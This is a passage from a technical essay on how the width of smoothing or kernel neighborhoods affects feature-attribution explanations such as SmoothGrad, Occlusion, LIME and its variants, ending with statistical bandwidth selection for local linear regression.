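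This is frequency across the picture, whereas the band-pass analysis in the previous section was about how the score varies as one pixel gets brighter. To connect the two, Mehrpanah and colleagues offer a theorem that a network whose score changes more sharply produces heatmaps with more fine detail when neighboring pixels tend to be alike, as they do in images. The proof uses an idealized description of very wide networks and a linear approximation of the picture around one sharp change, so much of the support for the claim has to come from experiments.

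For these they replaced ReLU with SoftPlus,

(1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)),

which rounds off the kink. A small β gives a gentle bend, and as β grows the curve approaches ReLU. They trained plain convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and on Imagenette at two image sizes, with ten random seeds for each data set. On average, expected frequency rose with β in every case. The same architecture, trained on the same pictures, gave grainier gradients when its units had sharper kinks.

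That is good evidence that the fine variation comes from the network, though stopping training early may have made the trend clearer. To compare networks of similar accuracy, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training when validation accuracy reached 80% on Fashion-MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on Imagenette. When they instead trained on Imagenette for about 200 epochs without this cap, the trend became less clear, and the smoother networks ended up less accurate. Perhaps the fine variation helps the network classify. But, as they acknowledge, ReLU networks also benefit from initialization schemes designed for them, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

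The second quantity, the explanation gap, concerns explanation methods. A method that smooths the gradient returns, in effect, the gradient of some other function f̃. For SmoothGrad, f̃ is the blurred model. The gap is the squared distance between the two gradients, added up over the data:

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

For the raw gradient, f̃ is f itself, so the gap is zero. The SoftPlus network is a separately trained model with its own predictions, not f̃, and its raw gradient also has a gap of zero. A developer who can choose the network can therefore have a heatmap that is both smooth and faithful, but an auditor who must explain an existing ReLU network can't get one by explaining the SoftPlus network instead.

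For many methods f̃ is only implicit, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy, the absolute change in expected frequency from the raw gradient to the smoothed one. By this measure, SmoothGrad altered the ReLU network's maps about twenty times as much as the SoftPlus network's. But it is a weak proxy for a change in content. It would be zero if every attribution in a heatmap changed sign, or if the pattern moved to the other side of the picture, because neither changes the power spectrum. Mehrpanah and colleagues count the insensitivity to shifts as an advantage. A large value shows that smoothing has changed the explanation, but a small value doesn't rule out a change.

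### Noise to remove or behavior to report

Smilkov and colleagues treated the grain as noise, and recent work still does. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) scores heatmaps by "Log-Inverse Noise Variance". In one version, a 3 × 3 filter compares each attribution with its eight neighbors, weighted so that the result is close to zero where the map varies smoothly. The score is −log₁₀ of the scaled average of the squared results, and a higher score counts as a cleaner map. The paper's own method reaches noise levels several orders of magnitude below its competitors'.

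This formula doesn't involve the network, so a uniformly gray heatmap gets the best possible score whatever it is supposed to explain. The paper also measures fidelity, which guards against that extreme. But when a real network's output depends on two neighboring pixels in opposite ways, the filter still counts the difference as noise.

The gradient of a fixed network at a fixed input is deterministic, so the speckle in a raw gradient map isn't noise in the statistical sense. SmoothGrad itself introduces randomness by sampling noisy copies of the input. The speckle also depends on the model. Bansal and colleagues found that raw gradients of robust classifiers show the object's outline without smoothing, while those of ordinary classifiers with the same architecture are speckled.

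Smoothing can hide the difference between an ordinary network and a robust one. Bansal and colleagues compared heatmaps for an ordinary ResNet-50 with the raw gradients of its robust counterpart, using SSIM, a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. As they averaged the ordinary network's gradients over more noisy copies of the input, up to 800, the score rose to about 1.4 times its starting value. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, raised it from 0.239 to 0.377. They warn that users may conclude that two quite different classifiers behave alike.

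The warning is fair, but greater similarity is not necessarily an error. Both networks recognize the same objects, and over wide neighborhoods they may well respond to the same parts of a picture. SmoothGrad would then describe the blurred models correctly but would not show the fine-scale differences between the networks.

There is also a good case for smoothing. A slope that holds only over a distance of 0.0006 describes a change too small for anyone to see or any camera to reproduce, so it is of little use to someone who wants to know which part of a photograph matters. But someone checking whether imperceptible changes could fool the classifier needs that fine variation. Both are asking about the classifier's real behavior at different widths, so "denoising" is a poor name for moving from the narrower width to the wider one.

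### When a gradient is informative

Günther and colleagues approach the same problem from what a reader can rule out. To measure the complexity of the candidate functions that remain, they ask how well a set of functions F can fit random labels. Draw n inputs, label each +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin, and find the function in F whose values agree best with the labels. The average agreement is the Rademacher complexity,

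R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where sᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. An explanation counts as informative if adding it to the prediction makes R strictly smaller.

Whether a gradient passes this test depends on what one already knows about f.

| What one knows about f | Is the gradient informative? |
|---|---|
| linear, with bounded coefficients | yes |
| within a small fixed distance of a linear function | no |
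| differentiable, with values between −1 and 1 | no |
| differentiable, with bounded gradients | no |
| bounded gradients that also change at a bounded rate | yes |
| polynomial of any degree, with values between −1 and 1 | no |
| polynomial of bounded degree, with bounded coefficients | yes |

The negative results for differentiable functions rest on a construction that starts with any function that fits the random labels. It bends the function inside a ball around x, too small to contain any of the labeled inputs, until the gradient at x is the required one. The function's fit to the labels doesn't change, so learning the gradient does not reduce the set of functions' ability to fit random labels. Limiting how fast gradients change prevents this, but limiting their size does not, because the bend can be sharp without being steep.

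The second row of the table is the most relevant here. A function that is linear apart from tiny, steep wiggles is easy to describe over a large neighborhood, but its gradient at a point depends almost entirely on the wiggles.

Smoothed gradients get no theorem. Günther and colleagues expect many of the results to carry over if the smoothing covers only a small neighborhood, but for that second row one can work out what a larger width does. Suppose f stays within η of a linear function g. The fitted slope for feature i is E[εᵢ f(x + ε)]/σ², and replacing f with g changes it by at most

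η E|εᵢ| / σ² ≈ 0.8 η/σ.

If the wiggles have height 0.01 and the smoothing width is 0.1, each smoothed slope is within 0.08 of the true trend. At a width of 0.001 the bound is 8, which is useless unless the slopes are very large. On this class of functions, smoothing therefore recovers the trend that the raw gradient misses, as long as the width is large compared with the height of the wiggles.

Smoothing a gradient, even over a wide area, does not make it informative if we know only that f is differentiable. Such a function can have narrow spikes that match any labels at any finite set of inputs. These spikes hardly change a Gaussian average, and a slight adjustment elsewhere can restore that average exactly. Günther and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that SHAP, which averages the model over much of the input space, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

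Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative if it comes with a guarantee that, within a radius r of x, it changes by at most δ per unit of distance. Their proof covers differentiable functions with bounded gradients. The distance that Lee and colleagues compute provides such a guarantee for a ReLU network, with δ equal to zero, because the gradient is constant up to the boundary of the linear region. But r is typically 0.0006. Günther and colleagues point out that their definition only classifies an explanation as informative or not. By that standard, a guarantee that covers practically no data can be enough to make a gradient informative.

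### Widening the noise and the patches

Bansal and colleagues mostly measured the effects of settings other than the input. They used GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, both standard image classifiers at the time, and a robust version of each. Making the models robust reduced their ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 51% for GoogLeNet and from 76% to 56% for ResNet-50. The tests used 1,735 pictures that all four models classify correctly. For each picture, they made a reference heatmap, changed one setting, and compared the two maps by Spearman correlation, SSIM, and the correlation between histograms of edge directions.

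SmoothGrad heatmaps made with a noise width of σ = 0.2 were compared with those made with σ = 0.1 and 0.3. All three values lie within or close to the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. Changing σ altered the heatmaps of the ordinary classifiers much more than those of the robust ones. The average Spearman correlation for the robust GoogLeNet was 2.5 times that for the ordinary one. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary GoogLeNet's average was at most 0.4, so changing σ from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3 substantially reordered its pixels on average.

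Some of that change comes from sampling error rather than the width. The maps averaged the default of 50 copies, and a separate test shows that 50 were too few for the ordinary classifiers. With σ fixed at 0.15, Bansal and colleagues compared maps from 50 copies with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800. The average SSIM was 0.64 for GoogLeNet and 0.79 for ResNet-50, against at least 0.96 for the robust versions. Because σ was fixed, these differences are sampling error. Smilkov and colleagues had seen little change beyond 50 copies, but they were judging by eye. Bansal and colleagues could have subtracted this error from the comparison of widths by repeating each map at a single σ with fresh noise.

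The robust classifiers' advantage is expected because their gradients are steadier. If the gradient hardly changes over the distance the noise covers, the average gradient is nearly the same at every noise width, and a few noisy copies of the input are enough to estimate it.

Occlusion also has a width, which is the side length of the gray patch that slides across the image. Bansal and colleagues illustrate its effect with a tennis ball on a black background of 224 × 224 pixels. When the ball was 84 pixels across, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank heatmaps because covering so little of the ball barely changed the score. When the ball was 19 pixels across, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. Choosing a suitable patch would therefore require knowing the object's size beforehand.

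The table gives the average SSIM on the photographs, beside the figures for the number of copies.

| Classifier | SmoothGrad: 50 copies against 100–800 | Occlusion: 29-pixel patch against 5, 17, 41 and 53 | Occlusion: 53-pixel patch against 52 and 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

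Robust training did not clearly make the maps more stable under large changes in patch size, and the ordinary ResNet-50 scored higher than the robust one. Bansal and colleagues suggest, for the similar case of LIME, that robust networks learned to resist small changes to pixels but not the removal of whole patches. The ordinary ResNet's score of 0.82 may also overstate how stable its maps are, because even a 53-pixel patch hardly changed the network's output on some pictures with very large objects, and two almost blank maps count as similar.

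Small changes in a heatmap can also matter more than the SSIM suggests. Bansal and colleagues used each heatmap to draw a box around the object, then measured the box's error against the object's true position. For ResNet-50, the error on a typical picture had a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.12 when the patch was changed by one pixel in either direction. Averaging over the whole data set hides most of this variation, because the error rises on some pictures and falls on others.

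A last test used Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest area that must be blurred to destroy the prediction. As the blur radius grew from 5 to 30, the maps tended to become more scattered for the ordinary ResNet and smoother for the robust one. Whether a larger blur radius makes a map smoother or more scattered can therefore depend on the model.

### Vision transformers

These classifiers are older convolutional networks. Many newer ones are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process them as a sequence. Mehrpanah and colleagues include some in their 2025 measurements. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad lowered expected frequency from 0.263 to 0.247 for a ResNet-50, but only from 0.222 to 0.221 for the transformer ViT-B/16. They also trained ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette, once with ReLU and once with GELU, a smoother unit. In both versions, SmoothGrad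 left expected frequency unchanged to three decimals. The GELU version had slightly grainier gradients than the ReLU version, the opposite of what their theory predicts, and they conclude that the architecture matters more than the unit.

We can't safely infer that σ is harmless in transformers, because there is only one SmoothGrad figure per network here rather than a series over σ, and expected frequency misses changes of sign and position. The grid of patches may also keep the frequency constant while the values inside it change. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, which maps how training images influence a prediction, shows smoothed maps for ViT-B/16 that still have a visible grid of 16 × 16-pixel patches, because the gradient has to pass back through the step that turns each patch into numbers.

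*DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, includes a test that adds Gaussian noise with σ from 0 to 2 and records how much the probability of the target class changes. The probability changed more for ViT-B/16 than for DeiT-III-B/16, another transformer with the same patch size, so the same σ disturbs ViT-B/16 more. However, the test measures changes in predictions, and a gradient can reverse while the prediction barely changes. In the example with two ReLUs, moving x from 0.005 to anywhere between 0 and 0.02 changes the output by at most 0.005, but the slope switches from 1 to −1 at 0.01.

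## What happens inside LIME as the kernel narrows or widens

As their width shrinks, SmoothGrad and C-LIME sample perturbed copies closer to x, so their explanations approach the gradient of a smooth model. LIME samples its copies before weighting them, so a narrower kernel discards distant copies without adding any near x. For images and text, LIME either keeps or removes each patch or word, so no copy lies between x and a version of x with one piece missing.

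### How the weights collapse

In an image divided into 20 patches, a copy with m patches switched off lies at a Euclidean distance of √m from x, so its weight is exp(−m/σ²). LIME switches off each patch with probability one half, so a typical copy has ten switched off. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of a copy. The table gives its approximate value for 1,000 copies (the package's default for images), including x itself.

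| Width σ | Weight with 1 patch off | Weight with 10 patches off | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 690 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 990 |

Most of the loss happens between widths of 2 and 1. At a width of 0.25, only x has any real weight, and there is about a 2% chance that even one of the other copies is missing just a single patch.

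When the kernel is so narrow that nearly all the weight falls on one point, the data barely constrain the slope, and the ridge penalty pulls every coefficient toward zero. Suppose an image has only one patch, and removing it lowers the score by 0.8. Without a penalty, the coefficient is 0.8 at every width, since a line can pass through both points. A penalty of λ multiplies it by S/(S + λ), where S is the weighted sum of squared deviations of the patch's on/off values. With 500 copies on and 500 off, S is about 245 at a width of 5 but 0.00006 at 0.25. With the usual λ of 1, the coefficient falls from about 0.8 at the larger width to about 0.00005 at the smaller one.

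*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces much of LIME's instability to these tiny weights. The study explained an image classifier's predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs, using ten random seeds for each, and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches by the Jaccard index, the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. At a width of 0.25, the index was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. When all coefficients are nearly zero, random variation in sampling determines their order. Removing the kernel made LIME more stable at these widths. Removing the penalty helped less, because many lines fit a single point equally well.

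Tan and colleagues call 0.25 the default width for images, but they use it with Euclidean distance, which the original paper recommends for images. The package's default is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two strings of zeros and ones. A copy with half its patches off is only 0.29 from x by cosine distance, and the package's kernel gives it about 50% of the full weight. The collapse therefore affects users who combine this width with Euclidean distance, not those who keep both defaults.

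A narrow kernel can reduce every coefficient to zero even when features are continuous. Gaudel and colleagues switched off binning and explained a random forest's prediction for one wine at three kernel widths. At 0.1, every coefficient was zero. At 0.75 and 100, LIME returned nonzero coefficients but ranked the features differently. For a rough calculation of the weights, suppose the data set's 13 chemical measurements are standardized and the wine is average in all of them. The squared distance to a typical perturbed copy is then about 13, so the copy's weight is exp(−1300) at a width of 0.1, about 10⁻¹⁰ at 0.75 and 0.999 at 100.

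### The target with unlimited copies

In principle, sampling more perturbed copies of the input would prevent the collapse, but LIME still would not return the gradient when its features can only be on or off.

Tan and colleagues show that weighting uniform on/off copies by Euclidean distance is equivalent to drawing copies in which each piece is on, independently, with probability

q = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)).

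Because the pieces are independent, the least-squares coefficient of piece j, without a penalty, has a simple form:

b_j = E[f | j on] − E[f | j off],

where every other piece is on with probability q. As the width shrinks, q approaches 1, and b_j becomes the drop in the score when piece j alone is removed. That is what Occlusion returns. As the width grows, q approaches one half, and b_j becomes the average effect of piece j when half of the other pieces are missing.

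A word's coefficient can have opposite signs in the narrow and wide limits. Suppose a model scores how favorable a review is, and the word "bad" raises the score by 0.2 when "not" is present but lowers it by 0.6 when "not" is absent. The coefficient of "bad" is 0.2q − 0.6(1 − q), where q is the weighted share of samples that contain "not". It is 0.2 in the narrow limit, −0.2 in the wide limit, and zero at a width of about 0.95. The narrow limit suits someone asking what "bad" does in the full review, and the wide limit what it does in fragments of the review.

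Switching patches off also moves an image a long way. On ImageNet, Tan and colleagues found that LIME's copies lie about 0.7‖x‖ from x, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a list of pixel values. Turning half of the image black would move it about as far, since √½ is 0.71. The kernel can reduce the influence of these copies but can't bring them closer. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reports a related result. For smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch, and integrated gradients also use points all the way from the image to a baseline.

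Both methods therefore depend on how missing patches are filled. When Tan and colleagues filled them with black, white, red, blue, yellow or the patch's average color, the average Jaccard index for the single top patch stayed below 0.7, even with more than 2,000 copies.

For continuous features without binning, the target does approach the gradient of a smooth model as the width shrinks. At ordinary widths, though, the neighborhood isn't centered on x. The package draws its copies from a Gaussian around the data's mean μ, and multiplying that by a kernel around x gives another Gaussian. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, give its center:

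(ν²μ + s²x)/(ν² + s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the copies and ν is the width in the form exp(−D²/(2ν²)), which matches the package's code. For ten standardized features the default ν is 2.37, and the center lies 85% of the way from x to the average row. By Stein's lemma, the coefficients are the average gradient around that center, so the "local" explanation mostly describes how the model treats average cases.

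### How binning can cancel or reverse a coefficient

Garreau and von Luxburg studied what happens when LIME bins the features but still weights copies by their actual distance from x. They took the easiest possible model, f(x) = a·x + b, which has the same slopes everywhere. The coefficient of feature j, with unlimited copies and no penalty, is

−a_j θ_j / (α_j(1 − α_j)).

Here α_j is the probability that a reweighted copy falls in the same bin as x, and θ_j is proportional to the difference in the reweighted bell curve's height between the bin's upper and lower edges. The formula equals a_j times (the feature's average value inside the bin minus its average value outside).

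When the bell curve is centered on the bin's midpoint, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero, however large a_j is. As the kernel widens, the center moves from x toward the data's mean. If x and the mean lie on opposite sides of the midpoint, the center therefore reaches the midpoint at some width, and the coefficient there is zero.

Garreau and von Luxburg analyzed LIME on the function f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight additional irrelevant features. At kernel width ν = 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally steep in both features. At ν = 0.53, the second coefficient fell to zero while the first did not, so a user would have concluded that x₂ didn't matter.

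They call this switching off a feature, but their formula implies that the coefficient also changes sign as the width passes the critical value. For example, suppose a feature has a slope of 1 and a standard normal distribution. An x of 0.5 then falls in the third quartile bin, from 0 to 0.67.

| Width ν | Coefficient of a feature whose slope is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.00 |
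| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| very large | 0.43 |

The value 0.5 is near the top of its bin, so most nearby copies outside the bin have higher values, and being in the bin means having a lower value. Over a wide neighborhood, more of the copies outside the bin are below it, so being in the bin means having a higher value. The sign can change even when the model is a straight line, without the fast and slow variation needed earlier, because with binning the coefficient compares copies inside the bin with copies outside it instead of measuring the slope.

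The Python package avoids this problem by measuring distance in bins. It counts the features on which a copy falls in a different bin from x, and ignores how far away the copy is. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyze this default version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. For a linear model, the width does not affect the target, because the kernel treats all copies outside the bin alike. The width still matters when features interact, as in the "not bad" example, and their analysis confirms that a coefficient can be zero at certain widths.

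How local is the default version? With four bins per feature, a reweighted copy matches x on a given feature with probability

1/(1 + 3 exp(−1/(2ν²))).

At the default width for ten features, a given feature falls in x's bin in 27% of the weighted sample, compared with 25% without a kernel, so the default kernel has almost no effect. Each coefficient is close to the average prediction in x's quartile of that feature minus the average prediction elsewhere, with the other features spread across all their bins. A narrower kernel would give more weight to samples whose other features are in x's bins, but it couldn't distinguish values within a bin, so LIME estimates the same coefficients for two cases in the same bins at every width.

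In *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) drew three features uniformly between −1 and 1 and set the outcome to 1 only if the first two both exceeded −1/3. If the second feature is below that threshold, changing the first doesn't affect the outcome. They trained a random forest on 400 such cases and ran LIME with kernel widths from 0.2 to 3.2 times the median distance between cases. At the smaller widths, LIME showed more clearly that the first feature's importance depends on the second.

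The formula for b_j accounts for this. With a wide kernel, the second feature exceeds its threshold in about two thirds of the copies wherever x is, so LIME gives the first feature about two thirds of its full effect even where that feature has no effect. A narrow kernel keeps the second feature near its actual value. Narrowing could help here because, with only three features, many copies still landed close to x. Bladen and colleagues also knew the right answer in advance, and they point out that without it there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width.

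### Drawing the copies at the chosen width

Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, s-LIME (smoothed LIME), draws copies at the desired distance and weights them all equally. For tables, it adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x, as C-LIME does, but it also limits the number of features in the explanation. For images, it fades each patch to a random strength between 1 − σ and 1, where 1 is the original patch and 0 is black. It does the same to segments of time series. As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient with respect to fading, if the model has one and s-LIME keeps all the features. The method doesn't work for text because a word can't be partly present.

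One comparison of s-LIME with LIME covered images, time series and tables, and used the kernel width with the highest average R² for each method. The data included COMPAS, which records whether US defendants reoffended, and FordA, a set of time series.

| Data | Model | R² of s-LIME | R² of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| MNIST | VGG16 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| FordA | ResNet | 0.73 | 0.10 |
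| COMPAS | neural network | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| COMPAS | logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| COMPAS | decision tree | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| COMPAS | random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

These scores favor s-LIME partly because R² depends on the neighborhood, and a smooth model is easier to fit in a narrow one. Recall, the share of the features a model really uses that the explanation also names, is better evidence. On COMPAS, s-LIME named all the features that the logistic regression used, while LIME named 52% of them. On a diabetes data set the figures were 100% and 88%. (R² also tended to be highest at the widths where the explanations found the right features.)

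For decision trees, the advantage in recall disappears, with 66% against 65% on COMPAS and 95% against 94% on the diabetes data. A tree's output is a step function, so copies close to x usually all get the same prediction, and the coefficients are zero. This explanation is accurate near x but not useful. LIME's scattered copies cross the steps, but s-LIME needs a wide neighborhood to do the same. Gaudel and colleagues suggest either a larger σ or a rule-based explanation.

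Sampling at the right scale still requires finding that scale. In explanations of the same ResNet on three time series, R² peaked at kernel widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. For a logistic regression, the same widths were best for every series.

Tan and colleagues also replace weighting with sampling, in two main versions. GLIME-Gauss adds Gaussian noise to x. Its fidelity was highest within a radius larger than σ, as expected when σ applies to each feature separately. GLIME-Binomial keeps the on/off copies but includes each piece with probability q, so it has the same target as LIME. Their bound on the number of copies it needs is exponentially smaller than their bound for LIME.

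GLIME-Binomial's high stability at small widths may reflect how little its copies vary. At the narrowest width, σ = 0.25, its top-20 lists had a Jaccard index of 0.95 with 128 copies and 0.998 with 1,024. But at that width the published formula switches off each patch with a probability of only 10⁻⁷, so all 1,024 copies of a 20-patch image would almost always be identical to x. Even if the experiments used the square root from LIME's code, only about seven copies would differ from x. With so little variation, the lists can agree across runs while containing little information about the model. At the widest setting, where the copies do vary, the index with 1,024 copies was 0.66. For on/off features, then, sampling removes the uneven weights, but small widths still produce few informative copies.

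### Explanations anchored to the prediction

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's binned surrogate generally doesn't match the prediction f(x) at x, even when the model is linear, and that sampling more perturbed copies of x doesn't fix this. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) require the two to match. Their features take the values −1 and 1, and an explanation is a list of weights w that satisfies w·x = f(x) and has at most k nonzero entries, counting any intercept.

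Their neighborhood is a probability distribution:

D(z) ∝ exp(−c·h),

where h is the number of features on which z differs from x. They write c as σ, but it grows as the neighborhood shrinks. In terms of LIME's width, c = 1/σ². At c = 0 every combination of features is equally likely, which corresponds to an infinite width. At c = 1 a copy flips each feature with probability 27%, and at c = 1.75, a width of 0.76, with probability 15%. These are the same draws as GLIME-Binomial's.

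The fidelity error measures how far the linear explanation w·z is from the model f, and is the average of (w·z − f(z))²/4 over the neighborhood. The relevance error measures how much the model's predictions differ from f(x) among cases that the explanation does not distinguish from x. It is the average of (f(z) − f(x))²/4 over only the copies z for which w·z = w·x. If an explanation attributes a loan approval to low debt and high income, and 2% of applicants who match on both are refused, the relevance error is 0.02.

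Relevance is usually what an applicant cares about, but it is much harder to minimize. For an anchored explanation, however,

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−c))^k × fidelity error.

The bound follows from anchoring, which makes w·z equal to f(x) on the copies that look the same as x, so the two errors are identical there. The relevance error is therefore at most the fidelity error divided by the probability of drawing such a copy. That probability is at least (1 + e^(−c))^(−k), the chance that all k features in the explanation keep their values. With k = 5, the resulting multiplier on the fidelity error falls from 32 at c = 0 to 4.8 at c = 1 and 2.2 at c = 1.75. A small relevance error does not guarantee a small fidelity error, because an explanation can be relevant and still imitate the model badly elsewhere.

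Koriche and colleagues tested this on neural networks trained on 16 data sets, explaining ten cases from each with k = 5 and 5,000 copies. At c = 1, LIME failed to match f(x) in all 160 cases. It often had the lower fidelity error because it didn't have to match f(x), but its relevance error was higher than that of their exact method on 15 data sets and tied on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. On Nomao, a classification data set, LIME's relevance error was 0.405 and the exact method's was 0.225. LIME wasn't designed to minimize this error, but the comparison shows that improving the overall fit can worsen the fit at the case being explained.

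They then varied c from 0 to 1.75 on four data sets. As the neighborhood narrowed, the relevance error fell steadily on three of them, by a factor of about 3 on Adult, a census data set for predicting income, and about 1.7 on two regression tasks. Part of this improvement is automatic, because most copies in a narrow neighborhood are nearly identical to x and get the same prediction. Even an explanation consisting only of an intercept equal to f(x) would have a relevance error approaching zero as the neighborhood narrows. A smaller error at a smaller width is therefore weak evidence that the explanation has become more informative.

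COMPAS was the exception, with no steady improvement. Koriche and colleagues attribute this to the network, which had the largest prediction error in the study, 0.405, and so perhaps little local structure to find. This explanation isn't convincing, because prediction error measures how well a network matches the data, and a network can match the data poorly while being very smooth. The next-largest error was 0.373, on a data set of postoperative patients, but the sweep over c didn't include that data set, so it can't help test the explanation. The COMPAS result could also be due to chance, since at c = 1 the exact method's relevance error averaged 0.070 over the ten cases, with a standard deviation of 0.130.

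The sweep reports errors and not coefficients, so it leaves open how often a feature changed rank or sign as c increased.

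## Bandwidth selection in statistics and what carries over to models without noise

Narrowing the neighborhood reduced Koriche and colleagues' relevance error almost automatically, so minimizing that error would not give a sensible width. Statisticians faced a similar choice long before anyone explained a classifier, because fitting a line to nearby data points requires deciding how near the points must be. They have developed many rules for this, called bandwidth selectors. We can use these rules to choose the width of an explanation only if the reasoning behind them also holds for a model that can be queried at will.

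### Fitting a line to noisy data

Schucany (2004) plots log income against age for 205 Canadian workers. Suppose we want to know the typical log income at age 40 and how fast it is changing there. Assume that each worker's log income is Y = m(X) + noise, where m is a smooth curve and the noise averages zero with standard deviation s. Local linear regression finds the a and b that minimize

Σ K((Xᵢ − x)/h) · (Yᵢ − a − b(Xᵢ − x))².

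Here K is the kernel and h is the statisticians' symbol for the width. The fitted a estimates the height of the curve, m(x), and b estimates its slope, m′(x). LIME does the same calculation, with altered copies in place of workers and predictions in place of incomes.

If the window covers everyone from 20 to 60, the line cuts across any bend in the curve, and surveying more workers won't correct this systematic error, called the bias. A one-year window has hardly any bend, but it includes only a handful of workers, so the line's slope depends heavily on which workers happen to be surveyed. The variance measures this random error. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

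For the height of the curve with one feature, the online textbook chapter *Bandwidth selection* gives the average squared error. When the noise has the same variance everywhere, it is approximately

(μ²θ/4) h⁴ + R s² L/(n h).

θ is the average squared second derivative of m, L is the length of the data's range, and μ and R are constants that depend on the kernel. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Their sum is smallest at

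h = [R s² L/(μ² θ n)]^(1/5).

More curvature calls for a narrower window, and more noise for a wider one.

Fan and Gijbels's *Local Polynomial Modelling and Its Applications* (1996) is the standard text on these methods, and Schucany describes it as thorough. Researchers still start from its formulas. For example, *A Partial Linear Estimator for Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) starts from them to choose bandwidths for estimating derivatives.

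### Slopes need wider windows than heights

With p features, a window of width h contains roughly n·h^p data points, so the noise in their average has a variance of order 1/(n·h^p). ("Of order" means proportional to, leaving out constants.) To get a slope, one divides a difference in height by a distance of about h, which divides the variance by another h². For a slope, then,

squared bias is of order h⁴, and variance is of order 1/(n·h^(p+2)).

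Masry and Mielniczuk (1999), in *Local linear regression estimation for time series with long-range dependence*, give this variance for independent noise. They add that the estimated slopes converge to the true ones only if n·h^(p+2) grows without limit. Ruppert and Wand (1994), in *Multivariate Locally Weighted Least Squares Regression*, and Lu (1996) derived the bias and variance for several features in more detail, with Lu covering the partial derivatives.

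The two terms balance at a width of order n^(−1/(p+6)). The corresponding width for the height of the curve is smaller, of order n^(−1/(p+4)). With 1,000 data points, one feature, and all constants set to 1, the best widths are 0.37 for the slope and 0.25 for the height. With ten features, they are 0.65 and 0.61.

The bias has two sources. With a Gaussian kernel and one feature whose density is q, expanding m around x gives

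fitted slope ≈ m′(x) + h² [m‴(x)/2 + m″(x) q′(x)/q(x)].

The term with m‴ moved C-LIME's slope in the worked example. The other term arises when the data are denser on one side of x, so the fit gives more weight to the curve's slope on that side. Lin, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal smoothing in nonparametric conditional quantile derivative function estimation*, study the slope of a conditional quantile, such as the median, instead of the mean. They also find a squared bias of order h⁴, a variance of order 1/(n·h³) and a best width of order n^(−1/7). Their printed bias formula leaves out the third-derivative term, but that term has the same order in h, so the omission doesn't change the rate.

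### Cross-validation

Cross-validation removes one data point, fits the line to the others, predicts the missing value and squares the error. It repeats this for every point and picks the width h with the smallest average squared error. *Bandwidth selection* explains that if the point is not removed, the fit can pass through every observation as h shrinks, so a width near zero always scores best. The chapter also warns that the average can have several local minima, so it is worth plotting against h.

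This average estimates the error in predicting a new observation, which is the noise variance plus the error in the curve's height. The noise variance doesn't depend on h, so the h that minimizes the sum also minimizes the error in the height. The method needs no formula for the bias, but it assumes that the noise in the missing point is independent of the noise in the others.

Choosing a width is harder for slopes because they are not observed. In *Gradient-based smoothing parameter selection for nonparametric regression estimation*, Henderson, Li and colleagues (2015) call this the main difficulty. Lin and colleagues adapt their solution to quantiles. They estimate the slopes a second time with a local cubic fit, which has much less bias, and choose the width that brings the local linear slopes closest to the cubic ones.

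They tested this on artificial data from a sine curve whose noise grew along the curve, with 100 or 200 points per sample and three different quantiles. Their benchmark was the width that minimized the error against the true slopes, which requires knowing the curve. Ordinary cross-validation had a mean squared error 28% to 65% above the benchmark's, compared with 4% to 17% for the method based on cubic fits.

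Theory also suggests that slopes need a different width from the curve. *Naive Penalized Spline Estimators of Derivatives Achieve Optimal Rates of Convergence* (2022) shows that, in local polynomial regression, the best width for the curve gives the best rate only for derivatives of even order, which excludes slopes because they are first derivatives. With one feature, using the curve's width makes the slope's squared error shrink as n^(−2/5) instead of n^(−4/7). *Scalar-on-function local linear regression and beyond* (2019), in which each input is a whole curve, also finds that derivatives need their own width. But in the simulations in *Local Polynomial Regression Based on Functional Data* (2011), cross-validation gave generally satisfactory slopes. The loss from using the curve's width depends on the curve and the noise as well as the rate, so it can be small in a particular data set.

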